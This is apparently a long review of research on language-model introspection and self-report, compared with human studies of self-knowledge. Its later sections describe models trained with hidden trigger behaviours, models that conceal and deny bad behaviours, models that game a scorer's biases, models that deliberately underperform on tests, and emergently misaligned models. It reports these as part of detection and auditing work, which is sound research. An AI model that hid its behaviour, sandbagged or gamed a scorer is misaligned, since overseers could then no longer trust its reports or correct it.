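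One test measures how often a model drops a correct answer when the user pushes back, with a separate rate for each academic subject. When asked how often it would do this, Llama 3.3 70B answered 0% for every subject, so its answers don't show where it is more likely to give in. It also answered 0% when asked about a capable AI assistant in general.

Across all nine tests, the average correlations with a model's measured behaviour were:

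| Source of the prediction | Correlation |
|---|---|
| The model on itself, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model on AI agents in general, from the same description | 0.16 |
| The model on itself, after seeing the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model on AI agents in general, after seeing the questions | 0.28 |
| Other models on themselves, after seeing the questions | 0.35 |
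| Average measured behaviour of the other models | 0.53 |

The models described themselves no more accurately than they described AI agents in general, and other models' answers about themselves predicted a model's behaviour better than its own answers did. When the researchers compared each model's answers with every model's behaviour, the fit was 0.27 for the model that gave the answers and 0.25 for the others. Frontier models' self-reports were not detectably better than those of smaller models, although a modest improvement is within the margin of error.

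Morris and Kurdi's participants predicted their own reactions better than outsiders who knew their demographic details, and on these tests the models had no comparable advantage. But the tasks differ, because people predicted a handful of reactions after a lifetime of having them, while the models had to predict rates over many situations, usually without a record of how they had behaved. When the researchers showed each model its own rates under a test's other conditions, its predictions correlated with its behaviour at 0.19, but those of a separate model that saw the same record correlated at 0.28. All these correlations ignore a model's overall level, so a model that correctly predicted that it gave way to users more often than other models, but not on which subjects, would score no higher.

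Naming the model made its answers more flattering to it. On the six tests where a high rate means harmful behaviour, models that worked from a description estimated their own rate as 0.15 lower than that of AI agents in general. On a knowledge test, where a high rate is good, they estimated their own rate as higher. Goedderz's participants also underestimated their scores, but they at least got the pattern right.

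### Which explanation fits the models

On present evidence, unawareness is the easiest explanation to support for models. Hahn asked people to predict their scores on the word test, but nobody in these studies asked a model to do so. Bai and colleagues had GPT-4 review its own answers for bias, which it largely missed, but that tests its judgment of a text more than its knowledge of itself. The closest evidence is the discrimination test in *Strangers to Themselves*. Models differed considerably from one another on this test, so each had something specific to itself to know. When the models were given a description of the test, their self-reports correlated with their behaviour at −0.11. After they saw the exact questions, the correlation rose to 0.26, the same as when they were asked about AI agents in general. Self-predictions added a little (0.15) to what other models' behaviour could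 predict, but that could come from either self-knowledge or a better reading of the questions.

Unwillingness to report is harder to rule out, though it can be partly separated from unawareness. On a test of whether models would misuse dangerous tools, the models denied nearly everything when a question named them or any other model. Those denials did not correlate with their behaviour, but their answers about AI agents in general did, at 0.26. So asking a model about itself suppresses something it can otherwise express. Removing the model's name brings out nothing specific to that model, so the suppressed information seems to be general knowledge about AI systems.

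*Strangers to Themselves* also used a list experiment, a polling method for embarrassing topics in which people report how many statements on a list apply to them, but not which ones. The method didn't help the models either. Even so, the researchers say they can't fully distinguish ignorance from strategic misreporting.

This evidence can't show whether Claude reflectively endorses its less biased answers or was only trained to give them. The drop in bias when Claude reasons first looks like a person overruling a first reaction, and the unchanged result for "cause" and "restore" fits this too. But training that rewarded inoffensive answers would produce the same results in a model that endorses nothing. Researchers can partly make this distinction in people, because a person can predict her score, disown it and explain why when she has little to lose by being honest. If a model did the same,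 it would still be weak evidence of endorsement, because training shaped the model's explanation as well as its answers to the questionnaire.

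## Whether a self-report reads an inner cause or guesses a plausible one

If someone asks a woman why she took an umbrella, she will probably answer that it looked like rain. She may remember looking at the sky and deciding to take it, in which case her report comes from access to what caused her behaviour. Or she may have picked it up out of habit and, once asked, used her general knowledge about umbrellas and weather to give the reason people usually have for carrying one.

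Someone who detects the inner cause of her behaviour and someone who guesses a plausible cause can give the same true report, so checking that a report is accurate doesn't show how the person arrived at it. Researchers can instead arrange for the real cause to be something nobody would guess, and see whether the person names it. Or they can show an outsider the same evidence about the person's behaviour and ask the outsider to explain it. If the person does better than the outsider, she has privileged access, which means she knows something about herself that the outsider could not infer. Someone who gives a sincere but invented account of her own behaviour or reasons is confabulating.

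### Causes that people failed to name

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, argued that people have little or no direct access to the processes behind their judgments and choices. On this view, people explain themselves using theories about what usually causes what, and they are right when the real cause happens to be plausible.

Some of their evidence came from an older experiment by Norman Maier. He hung two cords from a ceiling, too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other, and asked people to tie them together. When they were stuck, he casually set one cord swinging. Typically within 45 seconds, they tied a weight to a cord and swung it like a pendulum. Fewer than a third mentioned his hint, even when he pressed them. Some had earlier been shown a weight twirling on a cord, a hint Maier had found to be useless. All of these people said the useless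 hint had helped and the real one had not.

In one of Nisbett and Wilson's own small studies, 81 students memorised word pairs such as "ocean" and "moon" and then did tasks such as naming a detergent. Across eight such tasks, memorising the pairs doubled the share of students who gave the expected answer (Tide, for the detergent) from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students could recall the pairs, but almost none mentioned them as a reason. They said that their mother used Tide, or that they liked the box. In another study, 52 passers-by judged four identical pairs of stockings and chose the rightmost almost four times as often as the leftmost. Nobody mentioned position, and nearly everyone denied that it had mattered.

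The reasons students gave for naming Tide may have been truer than they look. Of every 20 students who gave the expected answer after learning the pairs, about ten would have given it anyway, and for them, having a mother who used Tide could be the whole explanation. The other ten may have pictured the box, as they said, because "ocean" had made the brand easier to think of. Researchers can detect the word pair's influence only by comparing groups, and a student can't make that comparison on her own. So the study shows that people miss some influences on their thoughts, but it is weaker evidence that they misreport the thoughts themselves.

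Nisbett and Wilson's observer test is harder to explain away. They had 152 students read a passage from John Updike's *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunk mother accidentally drowns her baby. Some versions left out a description of the baby's messy crib, and this made no detectable difference to the passage's emotional impact. Yet 86% of those who had read the description said it had increased the impact. Students who saw the description only afterwards predicted nearly the same effects as the readers reported. In a companion study with Nancy Bellows, Nisbett asked people which facts had influenced their judgments of a job applicant, and observers who had made no such judgments gave much the same answers. Both groups were mostly wrong about which facts had mattered, except for judgments of intelligence.

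*Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) argues that comparing participants with observers is a confounded test of access. A participant with perfect access and an observer with a good theory would both give the right answer, and so agree. Agreement counts against access only when both are wrong, as they were about the crib. The paper also calls Nisbett and Wilson's review of earlier research selective, and suggests that participants may have been responding to what they thought the researchers wanted. Other critics complained that Nisbett and Wilson had never defined the processes people supposedly can't report. These critics also reanalysed Nisbett's study with Bellows and found clear evidence of access.

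Nisbett and Wilson also admitted choosing situations in which they expected people to be wrong. They added that their own guesses about what would influence people had been no better than the participants' reports. That is a fair defence against the charge of picking only cases that suited them, but we still can't infer from a handful of such situations how often people are wrong in general.

### Choice blindness and thinking aloud

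In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues elicited false explanations more directly. They showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women and asked which face was more attractive. On some trials the experimenter used sleight of hand to give people the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. People noticed at most about a quarter of the swaps, even counting those who said afterwards that something had seemed wrong. Many explained a choice they had not made, and some praised details, such as earrings, that only the rejected face had. The researchers called this choice blindness.

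These explanations were about as detailed, emotional and confident as the ones people gave for their real choices. This suggests that people may construct their ordinary explanations in the same way. But someone who has to say what she likes about a photograph she is holding will naturally look at the photograph. She may have had reasons when she chose and not consulted her memory of them.

Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued in a 1980 paper, expanded into a book in 1984, that people can report what they are attending to at the time. Thinking aloud while solving a problem is therefore fairly reliable, and mostly slows people down. Reports made immediately after a short task can also be reliable, because some of the thoughts are still in memory. Reports become less reliable when the researcher waits, asks about many trials at once, or asks why a person did something, since a person who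 never thought about the cause has to infer it.

Ericsson and Simon's conditions explain much of what Nisbett and Wilson found. The passers-by looked at the stockings, not at their order, and then had to say why they had chosen a pair. This doesn't make their answers any more accurate, but a study of people who attend to their reasons might get different results.

### How well people know their own weights

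Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, ran such a study. Each participant made 100 choices between two rental homes that differed in nine attributes, such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. The researchers then worked out how much each attribute had counted. In the simplest model they used, the value of a home is

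$$V = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_9x_9$$

where $x_1$ to $x_9$ describe the home and $w_1$ to $w_9$ are the person's weights. A person who nearly always takes the larger home gets a large weight for size. The researchers also fitted versions with shortcuts, such as considering only the most important attribute, because many people don't weigh everything. Participants then reported their weights and said whether they had used each shortcut.

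For each person, the researchers correlated the nine reported weights with the nine fitted ones. The average correlation was 0.80 in one study of homes and 0.86 in another. It was 0.57 when people chose between real films, knowing they would have to watch a trailer for one of their choices. About half the participants in the home studies had used only one attribute, which is easy to report, but the averages were still 0.75 and 0.82 without them. People were worse at describing their method. Between 35% and 47% identified the right combination of shortcuts, compared with 17% expected by chance.

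These results surprised experts. The researchers described the home study to 147 decision scientists, who predicted an average correlation of 0.44. Only three predicted one as high as 0.80. Morris and colleagues think earlier studies of this kind of choice underestimated people's awareness partly because they assumed everyone weighs all the attributes, which only 40% of their own participants did.

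They then ran an observer test with better controls than the one in 1977. Each observer saw all 100 of one participant's choices and earned more for estimating that person's weights accurately. Observers averaged about 0.63 for homes and 0.32 for films, well below the participants. Observers demographically similar to the person they judged did no better than others, so the participants' advantage probably didn't come from knowing what people like them tend to want.

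Participants still had more information than the choices alone. They knew which decisions had been hard and what they had looked at first, and the researchers had told them at the start to pay attention to how they chose. Remembering a deliberate policy such as "take the bigger one" would be enough for a good score. This is access to a cause, but a fairly undemanding kind of access under nearly ideal conditions. It is compatible with the stocking study, because nobody there would have listed position as an attribute. People seem to know a good deal about the considerations they weigh and much less about influences they never treated as considerations.

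### Whether a model predicts itself best

Plunkett and colleagues gave GPT-4o a similar task, but they had first trained the model to use particular weights. Other researchers have used an observer test, in which a second model acts as the outside observer.

Felix Binder and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, fine-tuned a model to predict features of its own answers to hypothetical questions, such as the second character of what it would write. They trained a second model on the same facts about the first model's behaviour. The first model predicted its own behaviour better than the second model did, which they took as evidence of privileged access. When further training changed the first model's behaviour, its predictions changed to match. The advantage appeared only on simple tasks.

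A model can predict the second character of its answer by working out the answer and looking at the second character. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) point out in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that Binder's results are compatible with this kind of simulation. An outsider with different habits can't simulate the answer as well, so the model does have an advantage, but it need not have learned why it answers as it does. A person can likewise say which dish she would order by reading the menu and choosing one, without knowing why she chose it.

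*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* raises another problem, which is that Binder's two models differed in many ways besides which one was predicting itself. The study therefore compared each model with others of varying similarity, including near-twins that differed only in the random numbers they started training with. It covered 21 open models. For a pair of sentences, $S_1$ and $S_2$, the researchers measured a model's underlying preference as

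$$\Delta_{\text{direct}} = \log P(S_1) - \log P(S_2)$$

A second preference, $\Delta_{\text{asked}}$, comes from the probabilities of the model's possible replies to direct questions about the two sentences. If models have privileged access, a model's $\Delta_{\text{asked}}$ should match its own $\Delta_{\text{direct}}$ better than it matches that of a very similar model.

On 294 sentence pairs about which the models disagreed, the preferences models stated when asked never correlated above 0.25 with directly measured preferences, even within one model. After accounting for how similar two models were, a model's answers predicted its own preferences no better than another model's. All the models judged the sentences correctly more often than chance by both methods, so confusion about the questions doesn't explain the result. The same pattern appeared when models were asked which of two words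 was the likelier continuation of a text, including nonsense texts with no correct answer.

This test is strict, perhaps too strict. A near-twin shares almost all of a model's preferences, so a model could have perfect access to its own and still describe the twin's almost as well. The low correlations within each model are stronger evidence because they don't depend on this comparison. They suggest that a model's answers about a sentence are based largely on something other than what guides its writing.

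### How Claude adds 36 and 59

Researchers can also compare a model's answer with the computation that produced it. Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) does this for the sum 36 + 59, which Claude 3.5 Haiku gets right. The researchers replaced parts of the model with an approximation built from features, which are units that respond to something a person can usually describe, such as a number ending in 6. They then traced which features affected which.

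When the model adds 36 and 59, it runs two computations in parallel. One uses rough sizes, so something near 36 plus something near 60 gives something near 92. The other uses only the last digits. A feature that responds to adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9 promotes answers ending in 5, much as a person remembers an entry in an addition table. The two results combine to give 95, the only number ending in 5 that is close to 92.

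When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it replied that it had added the ones to make 15, carried the 1 and then added the tens. Children learn this method at school, but the traced computation never carries a 1.

The model had learned to add by predicting the numbers that follow sums in text, and to explain addition from text describing the school method. Ordinary training never checks the model's explanation against how it calculates, so there is little reason to expect the two to agree. Anyone who knew only that the answer was 95 would have given the same explanation, just as Nisbett and Wilson's observers gave the same explanations as the subjects.

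"How did you get that?" can be a request to show that the answer is right, and carrying the 1 does that. The researchers also said that their tracing method gave satisfying results for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. But this sum is still one of the clearest cases of a model describing a method it had not used.

### Injecting a concept

To show that a model can report an internal state, researchers need a state that the model could not guess from the conversation. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, created such states artificially. To get a vector for "dust", say, he recorded a model's activations as it was about to respond to a request to talk about dust, and subtracted its average activations for other words. He then added this vector to the residual stream while the model was answering a different question:

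$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

Here $h$ is the model's activation vector at one layer, $v$ is the vector for the concept, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the injection. In the prompt, the experimenters told the model that a researcher might inject a thought, and asked whether it noticed one and what the thought was about.

A model with "dust" added to its activations might just become more likely to write "dust". So Lindsey counted a trial as a success only if the model claimed to notice a thought before mentioning the concept, then named it correctly and wrote coherently. When the concept was injected at the best strength and the best layer, about two thirds of the way through the model, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials. The ordinary versions of the nine Claude models he tested raised no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection, so the true false-alarm rate is probably below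 3%. Injections didn't make Opus 4.1 more likely to answer "yes" to unrelated questions.

The model still failed about four times in five. Weak injections usually went unnoticed, and strong ones took over the model's writing, as when an injection of "vegetables" made it write that fruits and vegetables were good for it. When Lindsey left the warning out of the prompt and asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, the injection raised the share of "yes" answers from 20% to 42%, but only 2 of 50 answers suggested that the model had noticed the concept. He also stresses that the model may invent the other things it writes about an injected thought, such as that it feels intense or out of place.

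Another of his experiments resembles a choice blindness study. He put an irrelevant word, "bread", into Opus 4.1's side of the conversation and then asked whether it had meant to write it. The model called it an accident. When he also injected the vector for "bread" earlier in the conversation, the model accepted the word as intended. So it was relying at least partly on its earlier activations, not only on whether the word made sense. Johansson's participants mostly accepted a choice they hadn't made, without any comparable change to their brain activity.

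### What the models notice

Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the experiment on two large open models with 821 concepts. Neither model raised a false alarm, though the researchers ran only 30 and 50 trials without an injection. Among responses coherent enough to score, these were the highest rates at any layer:

| Model | Noticed an injection | Named the right concept |
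|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 54% | 14% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 32% | 13% |

The models often detected an injected concept but named the wrong one. Three quarters of Qwen's wrong guesses were "apple", whatever the concept, and "apple" was also Llama's most common wrong guess. If the models had been detecting the concept's meaning, their wrong guesses should have been related to it. Lederman and Mahowald compare this with Nisbett and Wilson's view of people, in which a person correctly senses that something has happened but makes up what it was.

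Even when the model names the injected concept correctly, it may not have noticed the injection. When the researchers stopped the injection before the model began to reply, correct naming fell sharply, which suggests that the injection had been directly causing the model to write the word. *Latent Introspection* (2026) avoids this problem by never injecting a concept while the model is writing.

Injection can also make a model agree with absurd claims. At one setting, Qwen claimed to feel as though it had hands 29% of the time, and agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow 16% of the time. Both rates were below its rate of noticing injections at that layer, so a general bias toward saying yes didn't explain the whole effect. In small open models, that bias may explain all of it. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) found that injection raised the probability of "yes"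 by the same amount for a question about injected thoughts as for a factual question whose answer was no, across all 40 settings it tried.

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) studied a somewhat larger model, Google's Gemma 3 27B, and found evidence that a general bias towards "yes" does not fully explain its reports of injected thoughts. Some features in the middle of the network make "no" the default answer when the model is asked about injected thoughts. An injection activates features in earlier layers that suppress this default. Naming the injected concept depends mostly on different parts of later layers.

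Gemma could not detect injected thoughts before its developers trained it to be an assistant. The earlier version claimed to notice one about 40% of the time, whether or not one was there. In another family of models, the ability appeared after training on pairs of better and worse answers, but not after training on good answers alone. When researchers removed the direction in Gemma's activations that makes it refuse requests, detection rose from 11% to 64%, while false alarms rose from 0% to 7%. Gemma's failure to report injected thoughts therefore seems to come partly from a trained reluctance to claim to have thoughts, which is closer to unwillingness than to ignorance.

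Singh and colleagues tested whether models notice that a concept has been injected into their activations or only that something is odd. In one condition, they left the activations alone and told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with a concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B, which had passed the ordinary test, often classified this as an injected thought. Even when they could choose between a manipulated prompt, a manipulated activation and neither, they did not reliably tell them apart. The researchers couldn't run the test on the Claude models that Lindsey had used. In one of his experiments, those models could copy out a sentence while also naming a concept injected into their activations as they read it, which shows that they can distinguish the text from the injected concept at least to some extent.

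Singh and colleagues also argue that a model could pass even a better test without representing its own states. A simple program that printed a warning whenever its activations became unusually large would detect many injections, but nobody would say that it was reflecting on itself. It would still have privileged access as defined here, because an outsider who saw only the text couldn't give the warning. Whether a report depends on an inner cause is a separate question from whether the system has a concept of that cause, and the injection experiments have mostly answered the first.

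Ordinary training never shows models their own activations, so there is little reason to expect them to become good at such reports. Geiping (2026), in *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models*, tried adding this feedback. Some models divide each layer into alternative blocks, or experts, and send each token to a few of them. Which expert a token went to is a fact about the computation, and with 256 experts a blind guess is right less than 1% of the time. Geiping reports that fine-tuned models learned to answer questions about this routing, and about how uncertain they had been about the next token, without losing their other abilities. This makes it less likely that something about transformers prevents them from reporting their own workings, but it doesn't show that a model without such training reads its internal states when it explains itself.

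## Language models that describe behaviour they were trained in but never told about

A concept that Lindsey adds to a model's activations doesn't persist into the next conversation, but the effects of fine-tuning do, so researchers can use fine-tuning to give a model a disposition they choose. They train the model on examples that all follow one policy but never describe it, then ask the model what it tends to do. Because they chose the policy, they can check whether the answer is correct.

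### Two forerunners from 2024

In *Can Language Models Explain Their Own Classification Behavior?*, Sherburn, Chughtai and Evans (2024) gave OpenAI's GPT-3 lists of 32 short strings of words, each labelled true or false by a simple rule such as "contains the word 'lizard'", and had it label one more. After fine-tuning, GPT-3 got over 90% right on ten kinds of rule, including on strings altered to detect a model using a slightly different rule. When asked to state the rule, it failed in all 200 cases. After further training on correct explanations, it still scored 0% on seven of the ten kinds. GPT-4, without fine-tuning, stated the rule 72% of the time on the kinds it classified best. GPT-3 could not describe the pattern it was following even though the labelled strings were still in its prompt.

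In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) put the examples in the training data instead of the prompt. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on distances between known cities and "City 50337", which was Paris. No training example identified it, and every city mentioned was at least 2,000 kilometres away. Across five hidden cities, the models later gave the correct name 56% of the time. Other models, trained on single coin flips, put more probability on a bias of 0.8 when the coin's bias was 0.8 than when it was 0.7, a difference that takes at least 122 flips to detect with 90% confidence. GPT-3.5 did worse when given up to 200 of the examples in the prompt than when fine-tuned, so the fine-tuned models probably weren't recalling a few training examples and reasoning from them when asked.

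One task came closer than the city and coin tasks to testing whether models can describe their own habits. Its training examples mixed two unnamed functions, such as subtracting 1 and multiplying by 3, and the models then had to say which functions they had been computing. They did slightly better than chance.

### From choices to self-descriptions

Betley and colleagues (2025), in *Tell Me About Yourself*, asked models directly about their own behaviour. Their best-known experiment goes like this:

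1. Write many questions that offer a riskier and a safer option, such as an even chance of a large reward or a smaller reward for certain.
2. Give the riskier option as the answer every time, without ever calling it risky.
3. Fine-tune a model on these questions and answers.
4. In a fresh conversation, with no examples in the prompt, ask the model to describe itself.
5. Repeat with a copy trained on the safer options.

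A copy of GPT-4o trained to choose riskier options described itself as a risk-taker, and a copy trained to choose safer ones described itself as cautious. Betley and colleagues found the same with models trained to write code with security flaws without mentioning them, and with models trained to play Make Me Say, a game in which the player must get someone to say a secret word without saying it first.

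*Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* repeated all three experiments on smaller open models. Its questions ranged from "Which do you prefer: risk or safety?" to a request for a dictionary definition of the secret word. Answers matched the training 100% of the time for risk, 85% for insecure code, and 66% and 56% for two secret words, "ring" and "spring". These percentages aren't comparable, because a random guess would be right half the time on the risk question but only one time in ten when picking the secret word from a list of ten.

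Reber's objection to forced choice applies to the risk result but not to Make Me Say, because a model trained never to be the first to say "ring" has to go against that habit to answer "ring".

Betley and colleagues also trained models to follow one policy when answering as themselves and another when playing a different character. The models described the two policies without mixing them up when asked about each. This counts against the idea that training on risky choices only makes a model inclined to talk about risk.

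Models were much worse at describing behaviour that depends on a trigger, a phrase or other feature of the prompt that sets the behaviour off. For example, a model might take risks only when a certain phrase appears. Without seeing the phrase, such models could sometimes tell that their behaviour depended on a trigger, but they didn't name it by default. One likely reason is that the trigger always came before the behaviour in training. Language models often can't reverse a relationship they have seen in only one order, a failure known as the reversal curse.

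### One vector for the choice and the description

Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, looked for what fine-tuning had changed inside such models. They used LoRA, whose correction adds $BAx$ to what part of a layer computes from its input $x$. At rank 1, $B$ is a single column $b$ and $A$ a single row $a$, so

$$BAx = (a \cdot x)\,b$$

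and the correction always points along $b$, whatever the text. Only its size varies. At higher ranks it could point in a different direction for every token. Wang and colleagues trained Google's Gemma 3 12B at rank 64 and found that the correction kept to roughly one line anyway. They compared the corrections on 20 tokens of a training question with those on 20 tokens of a passage about the Battle of Trafalgar, and nearly all of them lay along the same line.

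They then trained a single vector to add to the activations, instead of using LoRA. On the risk, hidden-city and unnamed-function tasks, the vector worked about as well as fine-tuning or better, both on the trained task and on questions about it. The ten words closest to the vector from a model trained to play safe included "lowering", "cautious" and "reductions", words of similar meaning in Chinese and Russian, and "clarinet".

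From this they drew what they call a fuzzy hypothesis. The original model already has a representation of the concept, which many of its processes use, and fine-tuning finds a vector that pushes the activations towards it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the original model takes the riskier option 30% of the time and answers "risk" to the question about risk and safety 10% of the time. If the push adds 4 to the log-odds of both,

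$$\ln\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \ln\frac{p}{1-p} + 4$$

the model now takes the riskier option 96% of the time and answers "risk" 86% of the time. The training rewarded only the first change, and the second came with it.

If this is right, a model should be able to report a tendency if the original model already had a concept and a word for it, and if the tendency applies everywhere, so that it still affects the model when someone asks about it. Risk-taking and writing bad code meet these conditions, but an arbitrary list of things to avoid and a habit triggered by a special phrase do not.

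The rerun on open models supports part of this. A single trained vector matched fine-tuning on all four measures, with self-description rates of 100%, 87%, 66% and 61%. The vectors for risk and insecure code were nearly at right angles, and when the researchers used one in place of the other, only 10% to 22% of answers matched the behaviour in question. What the model can say about itself therefore seems to depend on which concept the vector points to, rather than on a general ability to describe itself that fine-tuning switches on.

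A constant push explains other results less well. It should lead a model to describe every character as a risk-taker, but Betley's models kept their characters distinct. Wang and colleagues also found that a constant vector could produce trigger-dependent behaviour, apparently by changing which earlier words the model attends to so that it detects the trigger. These models followed the trigger almost perfectly, but their reports of having such a behaviour were less accurate than the original model's answers. A model couldn't name the unnamed functions when every layer was trained on them, but could when only a single early layer was trained, so where a model stores a habit seems to affect whether it can report it.

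### What the 2026 experiments add

In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) studied a behaviour that no single existing concept could describe. They invented 100 characters, each choosing one kind of product, and gave each character random weights on five attributes. Gregor Samsa, for instance, might strongly prefer quiet washing machines and slightly prefer expensive ones. They fine-tuned Qwen3 models of five sizes on the characters' choices and then, in separate conversations, asked the models for the weights.

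All five sizes learned to choose well, with correlations of about 0.9 between the intended weights and those implied by their choices. Only the largest, with 32 billion parameters, learned to report the weights. A better-tuned version of it reached a correlation of 0.83 between its reported weights and its choices, but long after it had learned to choose. The models with 4 and 8 billion parameters ended up with negative correlations, which Atkinson and colleagues can't explain. So a model can report something far more specific than a broad tendency, but it seems to need to be larger to do so, as Gemma 2 could easily report that it liked risk with only 9 billion parameters.

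The 14-billion-parameter model couldn't report its preference weights when the researchers trained all 40 of its layers, but its reports improved markedly when they trained only the first 10, 15 or 20. They suggest that the preferences have to sit early enough in the network for the model to use its existing machinery to put them into words.

To check whether the reports and the choices drew on the same stored preferences, Atkinson and colleagues trained 32 pairs of LoRA adapters, which are small, removable corrections to a model. One adapter in each pair went on a version of the large model that reported accurately, and the other on an earlier version that chose well but reported badly. They then scored how much each part of the adapter contributed to choosing and to reporting, and measured the similarity between the two sets of scores, where 1 means proportional and 0 means unrelated. It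 averaged 0.34 for the accurate reporters and 0.08 for the others. The two groups overlap, so a low similarity doesn't show that a particular model's report is wrong. The model might report accurately by some other route, and they call such a model a correct confabulator.

Results for a broader tendency fit the vector account better. Fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of bad answers can make it harmful in general, which is called emergent misalignment. *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026) found that such models rated themselves as more harmful, with no examples in the prompt, and that the ratings moved back when further training made the models behave better. Models that had only memorised the character of their first training data wouldn't have changed their ratings. The effect was clear in models trained on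 trivia but weak in models trained on code, which often replied with unrelated code. A model that has taken on a nasty character may also call itself nasty because the character talks that way, and on the vector account this may be no different from a self-report.

### The five ingredients again

The recipe model is the best-documented failure, and Agarwal's results from other conditions affect how to interpret it. The model named 0.48 of the five banned ingredients on request before fine-tuning and 0.16 afterwards. He also trained a version by reinforcement learning. The model wrote eight recipes for a dish, and training made the ones with fewer banned ingredients more likely. That version avoided all five ingredients in about 92% of ingredient lists but named only 0.07 of the five.

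The original model used the ingredients freely and had no ban to report, so its 0.48 must have come from guesses. The result therefore doesn't support Agarwal's reading that training removed an ability to report. In his most direct question, Agarwal told the model that it had been trained to avoid certain common ingredients and asked which. The original model, which had no such training, named at least one of the five in 65% of its answers, and the fine-tuned model did so in 19%. The original model must have been guessing here too.

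He rewarded one version for avoiding the five ingredients when speaking for itself and for including them when describing a chef. It went back to using them almost everywhere, and only 3% of its lists contained none of the five. Yet it got the best score on the reporting question, 0.76, so that question seems mostly to measure how readily a model writes the word "garlic".

The recipe model also has to write words it learned not to write, whereas a risk-taking model can answer "risk" freely. This can't be the whole explanation, because the Make Me Say players named a word they had learned not to say. But their training also taught them to steer conversations towards that word, while nothing in the recipe training drew the model towards garlic.

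Agarwal tried telling the model the answer by mixing 20 questions and answers that listed all five ingredients into the training data, about 2% of the total. The score on the indirect question stayed at 0.16, while the share of answers to the direct question that named at least one ingredient rose from 19% to 43%. Twenty examples may have been too few. It's also possible that the indirect question failed to bring out knowledge the model had, which would fit with its accurate predictions of what it would cook with.

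Model size is another possible cause. Atkinson's small models couldn't report arbitrary weights either, and Llama 3.1 8B is no bigger. Nobody has yet run the recipe experiment on a large model, or asked a model to identify the banned ingredients without writing their names, for example by number.

### Training models to report

A small amount of extra training might get a model to report a habit that it doesn't mention in its ordinary answers. Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, tried this on Llama 3.3 70B. They trained hundreds of copies of the model, each to have a known behaviour, such as adding errors when asked to fix spelling or playing down fire risks. They then trained one adapter on all the copies, so that attaching it to any copy made that copy state its own behaviour when asked a general question about itself. In a second stage, they rewarded accurate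 reports over invented ones. The adapter can be attached to a new model without further training.

They tested the adapter on AuditBench, a set of 56 models unlike any in the collection. These models have hidden bad behaviours, such as covertly favouring one country's interests, and were also trained to deny them. An AI investigator using the adapter found the behaviour 59% of the time, compared with 53% for the next best tool. Any of ten guesses could count as a success. With the adapter attached, 50 of the 56 models correctly described their behaviour at least once when asked directly.

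Nine other models answered harmful requests written in code and otherwise behaved normally. Using the adapter and a program that condensed many answers into five guesses, the researchers identified the behaviour 58% of the time. They identified it at least once for seven of the nine models. The models reported complying with harmful requests but never mentioned the code. Shenoy and colleagues think this is because the code's name had appeared only in users' messages, which the models read but did not learn to write. This could also explain why Betley's models didn't name their triggers.

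A model trained to exploit the biases of an automatic scorer, and to conceal this, reported 16 of its 52 habits with the adapter and 2 without it. But it never reported that its aim was to please the scorer.

The adapter also produces many false reports. Some form of deliberate underperformance was described in 33% of answers from two models that deliberately underperform on tests, compared with 16% from other misbehaving models that don't underperform. One such answer therefore only about doubles the odds that the model is underperforming. When the adapter was attached to the original Llama model, many of the answers described behaviours from the training collection that this model didn't have.

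*Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* tested the smaller Qwen3 version of the adapter independently, on eight models. Each of 100 questions counted as a success if any of five answers was right. The adapter averaged 39%, but it scored 100% on a model that slipped French phrases into its replies when the prompt contained some French, and 0% on one that switched entirely to French after a code word. Across all eight, 59% of the answers described a behaviour the model didn't have.

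The same researchers trained a separate adapter for each model. They found the direction in which the model's activations moved on its own training data, then trained the adapter to keep the activations pointing that way while the model answered questions about itself. The method scored 66% and cut the false reports to 29%. It produced no correct reports with a random direction. The adapter's reports on the French-switching model were almost never right until that model had learned the behaviour, so the adapter wasn't simply summarising the training data. The method assumes that the behaviour lies along a direction, as Wang and colleagues proposed, and that the model fails to report it because the direction is not active when someone asks.

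Shenoy and colleagues argue that their adapter draws out information the model already has, though they don't claim that it makes models introspect. On Qwen3-14B, adding one fixed vector at one layer more than doubled the rate of correct reports, and a rank-1 adapter at a single layer did 69% as well as a full one. The fixed vector is the same for every model, so it can't contain the answers, and the differences between the reports must come from the models. This is good evidence that at least some of these habits were close to being reportable. It is weaker evidence about the habits that the adapter missed, which might be stored in a form that this kind of adapter doesn't reach.

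Training a model on measurements of its own behaviour is less promising. *Strangers to Themselves* fine-tuned four models this way, and their self-reports improved only on the kinds of question used in the training. The training also changed the models, so the measurements described them as they had been before fine-tuning.

Apart from the rows that mention an adapter, the table shows what models could report without any training in reporting.

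| What the model had learned | Model | What it reported | What it did not report |
|---|---|---|---|
| To prefer risky options | GPT-4o; Gemma 2 9B | That it prefers risk (100% of answers for Gemma) | – |
| To write insecure code | Qwen2.5 Coder 32B | That its code is insecure (85%) | – |
| To get someone to say a secret word | Gemma 2 27B | The word (66% and 56%) | – |
| To be harmful in general, from narrow training | Models trained on trivia or code | That it is harmful, clearly for trivia and weakly for code | – |
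| Distances to a hidden city | GPT-3.5 | The city's name (56%) | – |
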